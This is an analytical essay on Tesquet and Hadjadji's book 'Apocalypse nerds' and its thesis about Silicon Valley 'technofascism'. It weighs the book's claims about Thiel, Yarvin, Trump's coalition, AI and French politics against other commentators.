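Tesquet's description of Palantir as a theory of the state is part of a larger argument that he and Nastasia Hadjadji make in *Apocalypse nerds: Comment les techno-fascistes ont pris le pouvoir* ("How the technofascists took power"). Éditions Divergences published the book in September 2025. Hadjadji writes about the political economy of technology and is also the author of *No crypto* (2023), a critical book on cryptocurrencies. She and Tesquet agree on most of the history, but they sometimes explained it differently in the January 2026 interview.

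The title alludes partly to the film *Apocalypse Now* and partly to a January 2025 article in the Financial Times, in which Peter Thiel used "apocalypse" in its Greek sense of revelation. Hadjadji thinks Thiel wants to give the world the instruments of a revelation that could lead to an anti-democratic order, and that he is already financing its beginnings. Tesquet defines the apocalypse as what lies between time and its end, and thinks venture capitalists work in that interval, trying a hundred ideas in the hope that one will make a fortune and perhaps save humanity. He calls this the etymological sense, but the Greek word means revelation, as Hadjadji uses it.

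### From libertarianism to technofascism

Tesquet's argument starts with American libertarians, a marginal movement that needed allies. Traditional libertarians want free markets and want to leave people alone over drugs, guns or prostitution. According to Tesquet, the movement shifted in the 1980s and 1990s towards the paleoconservatives, on the right of the Republican Party, which produced paleolibertarianism. This keeps the free market but adds a hierarchical and segregationist view of society. His clearest example is Hans-Hermann Hoppe's *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001), which he reads as a plea for a form of monarchy and for physically excluding people with "alternative" ways of life, such as communists and homosexuals.

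In Tesquet's account, technology owners then adopt these ideas "almost mechanically", because libertarianism was already their dominant creed and the paleolibertarian variant, based around the Mises Institute in Alabama, became central to American libertarianism. This is the weakest step in the argument, since an owner can want low taxes and light regulation without following the institute into monarchism.

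The evidence about particular people is better. *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* (Durand Folco, 2026), an article that cites the book, focuses on Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who has blogged since 2007 and thinks a competent king should run the state like the head of a private company. Thiel financed Yarvin and has supported J.D. Vance since 2015, and Vance acknowledged Yarvin's influence in 2024. In 2009, Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." These links reach a vice-president, but they involve only three men, too few to represent an industry.

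The origin of Thiel's politics is less clear. Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs and one of the two interviewers, asked whether the influence the book traces to Joseph de Maistre, an early enemy of the French Revolution, was real or just intellectually attractive. Hadjadji said it was real and that Thiel draws on this heritage. Tesquet added that Yarvin openly claims it, though the ideas have changed a lot in crossing the Atlantic. In Organizing My Thoughts' *Silicon Valley's Billionaire Cults Are Coming for Democracy*, Gil Durán instead says he believes Thiel found his entire worldview in *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicted the collapse of democratic nation-states and the rise of wealthy people beyond their laws.

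Tesquet uses "technofascism" for the meeting between authoritarian libertarianism, an ideology, and Trump's second administration, an exercise of power that is turning fascist. Hadjadji defines the term more broadly, as the way modern technology reshapes historical fascism and drives a counter-revolution against the nation-state and democratic deliberation. Tesquet's definition is easier to test because it requires both the ideology and that exercise of power.

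Finally, Hadjadji said that people no longer overthrow states but hollow them out. In her account, the technofascists would keep the army and the police, but automate and privatise them, and would get rid of redistribution. Tesquet expects states to compete with private entities that offer the same services. The model is the "network state" of the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, in which an online community acquires scattered pieces of land and then seeks diplomatic recognition.

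The real cases so far are modest. Durand Folco cites Starbase, Texas, a village of about 300 people, most of them SpaceX employees, which voted in May 2025 to become a municipality. Elon Musk's company now dominates the town, but Texas and federal law still apply there. Musk's Department of Government Efficiency is a bigger example of hollowing out the state, and Durand Folco sees it as a version of Yarvin's plan for total executive power. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that anyone followed the plan. Durand Folco describes his own work as interpretive and says it involved no field research.

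### Rival factions

According to the book's subtitle, the technofascists have taken power. But in the interview, Tesquet said that national conservatives and post-liberals were currently imposing their agenda within Trumpism, and that technofascism had not been especially welcome at a recent National Conservatism conference. He reconciles these claims by treating the return to nation-states as a stage towards further fragmentation. This is a prediction, which the national conservatives presumably do not share.

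*Apocalypse Nerds* draws on *Behemoth* (1942) to explain how such a divided coalition can work. In that book, the exiled German jurist Franz Neumann described the Nazi regime as a set of competing factions. In Tesquet's summary, the regime drew its strength from organising these conflicts, and Hitler's role was to make the factions coexist. Tesquet thinks Trump has no coherent ideology but is exceptionally good at producing political energy, which others try to capture. Vance links the technology owners to the rest of the coalition, and Thiel paid for much of Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

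Tesquet also thinks people on the left expect too much consistency from their opponents. He pointed to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which honours, among others, an Italian futurist, Ayn Rand, Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol. Chaudoit and Levy, who recorded a podcast with the pair on 4 September 2025, presented the same material as a "coherent project", which is almost the opposite of the *Behemoth* comparison.

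The comparison is a good answer to the objection that Trump's coalition is too divided to be fascist. But if unity and division both fit the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. Neumann was also describing the party, the army, the bureaucracy and big industry, which each had power of their own, whereas some of the groups around Trump are closer to networks of writers and donors.

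It is also unclear whether the coalition can survive Trump. La Vie des idées (2026) reviewed A. Miranda's book on Yarvin's neoreactionary movement. Miranda thinks the movement has helped to reshape democratic politics even though its monarchist coup never came. According to the review, nothing indicates that anyone but Trump could hold the tendencies of the far right together. If no one else can, Vance will struggle to play the part Tesquet gives him.

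### What they say about AI

AI first enters the argument as a form of religion. Hadjadji describes the heads of big technology companies as believers in transcendence through the machine, who hope to upload their brains, colonise space and push back death, at least for an elite. Tesquet sees this as a serious division in the coalition, because a promise of salvation by AI competes with a worldview based on God and moral order. He thinks the two camps can ally tactically but have very different ideas of power.

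Tesquet also said that people dwell on Thiel's seminars about the Antichrist and pay less attention to his recent investments in uranium enrichment. In Tesquet's view, these investments are based on the assumption that AI will need massive amounts of energy, perhaps from small modular reactors or even nuclear fusion, and he reads Thiel's portfolio as a political manifesto. His point about the investments is the part of the interview closest to his reporting on Amesys, and it is much easier to check than a claim about Thiel's theology.

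Hadjadji worries more about who owns AI. Verdier argued that the technology itself was not the problem, since public research and open-source models had been possible. Hadjadji accepted that nobody was going to stop public researchers or local AI projects, but a handful of companies produce most AI, and she wants the left to oppose their data centres more directly. She said that when a data centre opens in the United States, electricity prices rise and households pay the difference. This can happen, but it depends a lot on how local regulators divide the cost of new power plants and lines.

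She called the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, almost harmless and said nobody was using it. She gave more credit to the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and had allowed some action against Musk's network X. Many of the AI Act's obligations had not yet come into force in January 2026, so the lack of use was poor evidence that the law is weak, though she may be right that it is.

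### Is it fascism?

Verdier had met people who wouldn't open the book because the word "fascism" on the cover made them expect a militant tract. Hadjadji replied that the French tend to reserve the word for historians, as if fascism belonged only to the twentieth century. She and Tesquet see it as both a regime and a process that can restart in new forms under the right circumstances. Tesquet thinks arguing about the term is healthy, and he acknowledged that nobody in the Trump administration explicitly claims the legacy of Nazism or fascism.

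Tesquet relies mainly on the historian Roger Griffin's concept of palingenesis, the rebirth of a nation or political body through purification. He finds this idea in some transhumanist writing as well as on the religious right. But Griffin defines fascism as a myth of rebirth combined with ultranationalism, and billionaires who want to leave the nation-state for private cities fit the second part poorly. Trump's promise to restore America fits the definition much better, as Hadjadji pointed out. The word "fascism" therefore suits the technology owners' alliance with Trump better than the owners on their own.

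Another historian, Robert Paxton, might have served Hadjadji and Tesquet better. *La sommation technologique* (Régnauld, 2026) opens with his comparison of fascist regimes to a two-part glue, in which a shared hatred of liberalism bonds fascist dynamism to conservative order. Hadjadji and Tesquet similarly think the members of Trump's coalition share few principles but have the same enemies, such as democratic institutions and international law.

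Calling fascism a process makes the claim harder to refute. The United States held midterm elections in November 2026, and the opposition won both houses of Congress. That would be very strange under a fascist regime, but it is compatible with a process that is incomplete or has stalled. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the book's subtitle than against its argument.

Other writers disagree about the word without discussing the book. The philosopher Alberto Toscano defends applying the category of fascism to the present in Contretemps' *Contre le fascisme tardif*. By contrast, *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, an essay on the artist Grégory Chatonsky's website, takes the spread of "technofascism" as a sign that the concept is weak and calls it an almost journalistic reading of events. Popularity doesn't make a concept weak, but the complaint about journalistic readings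 is fair when people use the word for any billionaire who appears with Trump. Tesquet's definition requires more.

### Believers, opportunists and capitalism

Jean-Louis Missika, a sociologist and the other interviewer, made what is probably the most damaging objection. He said that Thiel and Andreessen were a minority in Silicon Valley, and that the other executives had joined Trump out of pragmatism and would adapt if the Democrats won fair midterms.

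Tesquet largely agreed. He said that national conservatives such as Steve Bannon distrust the technology elite for this reason, and that they see the public loyalty of Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg as only a token. He made an exception for Thiel, whom they regard as a central ideological figure, and for people like David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. This reply is sensible, but it narrows the thesis considerably, to the claim that a few investors hold the ideology and many richer people have found it useful to go along with them.

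Durand Folco argues that the coalition could not exist without a common political vision, and so is more than an alliance of convenience. But he finds two ideologies in it, paleoconservatism around Trump and "neoreactionary accelerationism" in Silicon Valley. That seems closer to Tesquet's alliance against common enemies than to a common vision.

Hadjadji puts less weight on ideology than Tesquet. She called her reading "more Marxist" and said the biblical language draws attention away from a strategy of financial conquest. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* similarly interprets Thiel's Antichrist as a stand-in for his business competitors. Tesquet thinks the fear of collapse is sincere, and that these men confuse the end of the world with their own end. Thiel could believe in the apocalypse and still want Palantir's shares to go up. Hadjadji overstated her case when she said defence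 was now the main source of growth for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, and the others' civilian businesses are much larger than their defence work.

The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so Missika's forecast can soon be properly tested. Political donations will be better evidence than public compliments. If most executives move back towards the Democrats, he was right about them. If they don't, the result will be less clear, because Trump will still run the executive branch, with its contracts and regulators, and a pragmatist would have good reasons to stay on his side.

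Another criticism is that the book focuses too much on individuals. Points d'ancrage's *Au-delà de Thiel & Musk, comprendre le techno-fascisme comme processus structurel* (2025), a blog post that takes *Apocalypse nerds* as one of its two starting points, treats Musk and Thiel as products of a change in capitalism. It calls this change "tokenisation", meaning the reduction of objects, relationships and thoughts to units that can be computed and traded. The post warns that treating technofascists as the main enemy can let bankers, insurers and advocates of "ethical" technology pass for a reasonable alternative while they profit from the same systems.

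The political warning is good, but the theory behind it is much less convincing. Language models split text into units called tokens in order to encode it, which is little evidence about whether capitalism can coexist with democracy. A tendency that affects all of digital capitalism also can't explain why so many executives moved to Trump around the 2024 election and not in 2016.

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine offer a structural explanation that does account for the timing. According to Guillaud (2026), in *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l'oligarchie*, their book *Against Tech Oligarchy* argues that the technology slump after the pandemic pushed billionaires towards Trump. Hadjadji could probably accept this without conceding much. Ugo Palheta, who hosted the pair on Spectre, also combines the two levels, describing technofascism as a constellation of ideas, a fraction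 of the bourgeoisie and a symptom of changes in capitalism.

Régnauld, a sociologist who cites *Apocalypse nerds* for the term, adds that a focus on Americans lets the French believe the problem comes from elsewhere. He also insists that the technology sector is not a single ideological bloc. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, Guillaud (2026) sums up Régnauld's account of the French pro-technology camp as "ordinary capitalist radicalisation".

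Tesquet did discuss France in the interview. He called the far-right politician Sarah Knafo's imitation of American strategies almost "cosplay", and said the billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin likes to see himself as a French Thiel. French law forbids private donors from financing campaigns on the American scale, so Stérin has to work through training, networks and the media.

### Remedies, and the word in French politics

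Verdier's one regret was that only the last two pages of the book call for action. They mention local solidarity and empathy, which he doubted were enough to counter a geopolitical threat. Missika joked that the answer would be the next book. Hadjadji replied that resistance should start from material things such as data centres, resource extraction and the privatisation of infrastructure. She also wants the left to give up the old Marxist hope of emancipation through technology and work out what could follow capitalism, which she admitted was a huge task.

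This answer covers where to resist but not who should do what. Régnauld is more specific. He wants people to decide democratically which technologies to reduce and what to use the rest for. The possible means he lists include trade unions, public services, a right not to digitise some activities, and social ownership of infrastructure. Prévost (2026), in *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme*, sees a political opening because opposition to AI and data centres went mainstream that year, and urges the French left to take up the issue before the presidential election.

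The most practical remedy in the interview already exists in France. Hadjadji raised limits on campaign money as a possible brake on the American model, and Tesquet agreed that they slow its French imitators. Verdier added the rules on political advertising and personal data, and warned that all three protections could disappear. Defending them is less exciting than a new utopia, but it follows more directly from the book's account of how Thiel helped make a vice-president.

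It is difficult to know how far *Apocalypse nerds* has influenced French debate. Asma Mhalla's *Cyberpunk*, which is on a similar subject, has sold more than 50,000 copies in France and has an English edition, so the subject clearly has a large audience. The word "technofascism" is also older than Tesquet's book. Guillaud (2026), in *Programmer la prise de pouvoir*, links to a November 2024 review about whether there would be an alternative to technofascism.

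On 28 April 2026, Hadrien Clouet, a deputy for the left-wing party La France insoumise, submitted a written question to the economy minister. *Palantir est un ennemi national* described Palantir as an ideological enemy serving "international technofascism", but did not mention *Apocalypse nerds*. In September, *Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld* (Saliou, 2026) offered a podcast guide to the technology debate for the presidential campaign.

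People on the French left use the word "technofascism" in different ways. Clouet wanted the government to encourage national substitutes for Palantir, and mentioned ChapsVision as a candidate. But Cervera-Marzal (2026), in *Un technofascisme à la française*, includes the promoters of "so-called digital sovereignty" in the techno-reactionary bloc that he sees forming in France.
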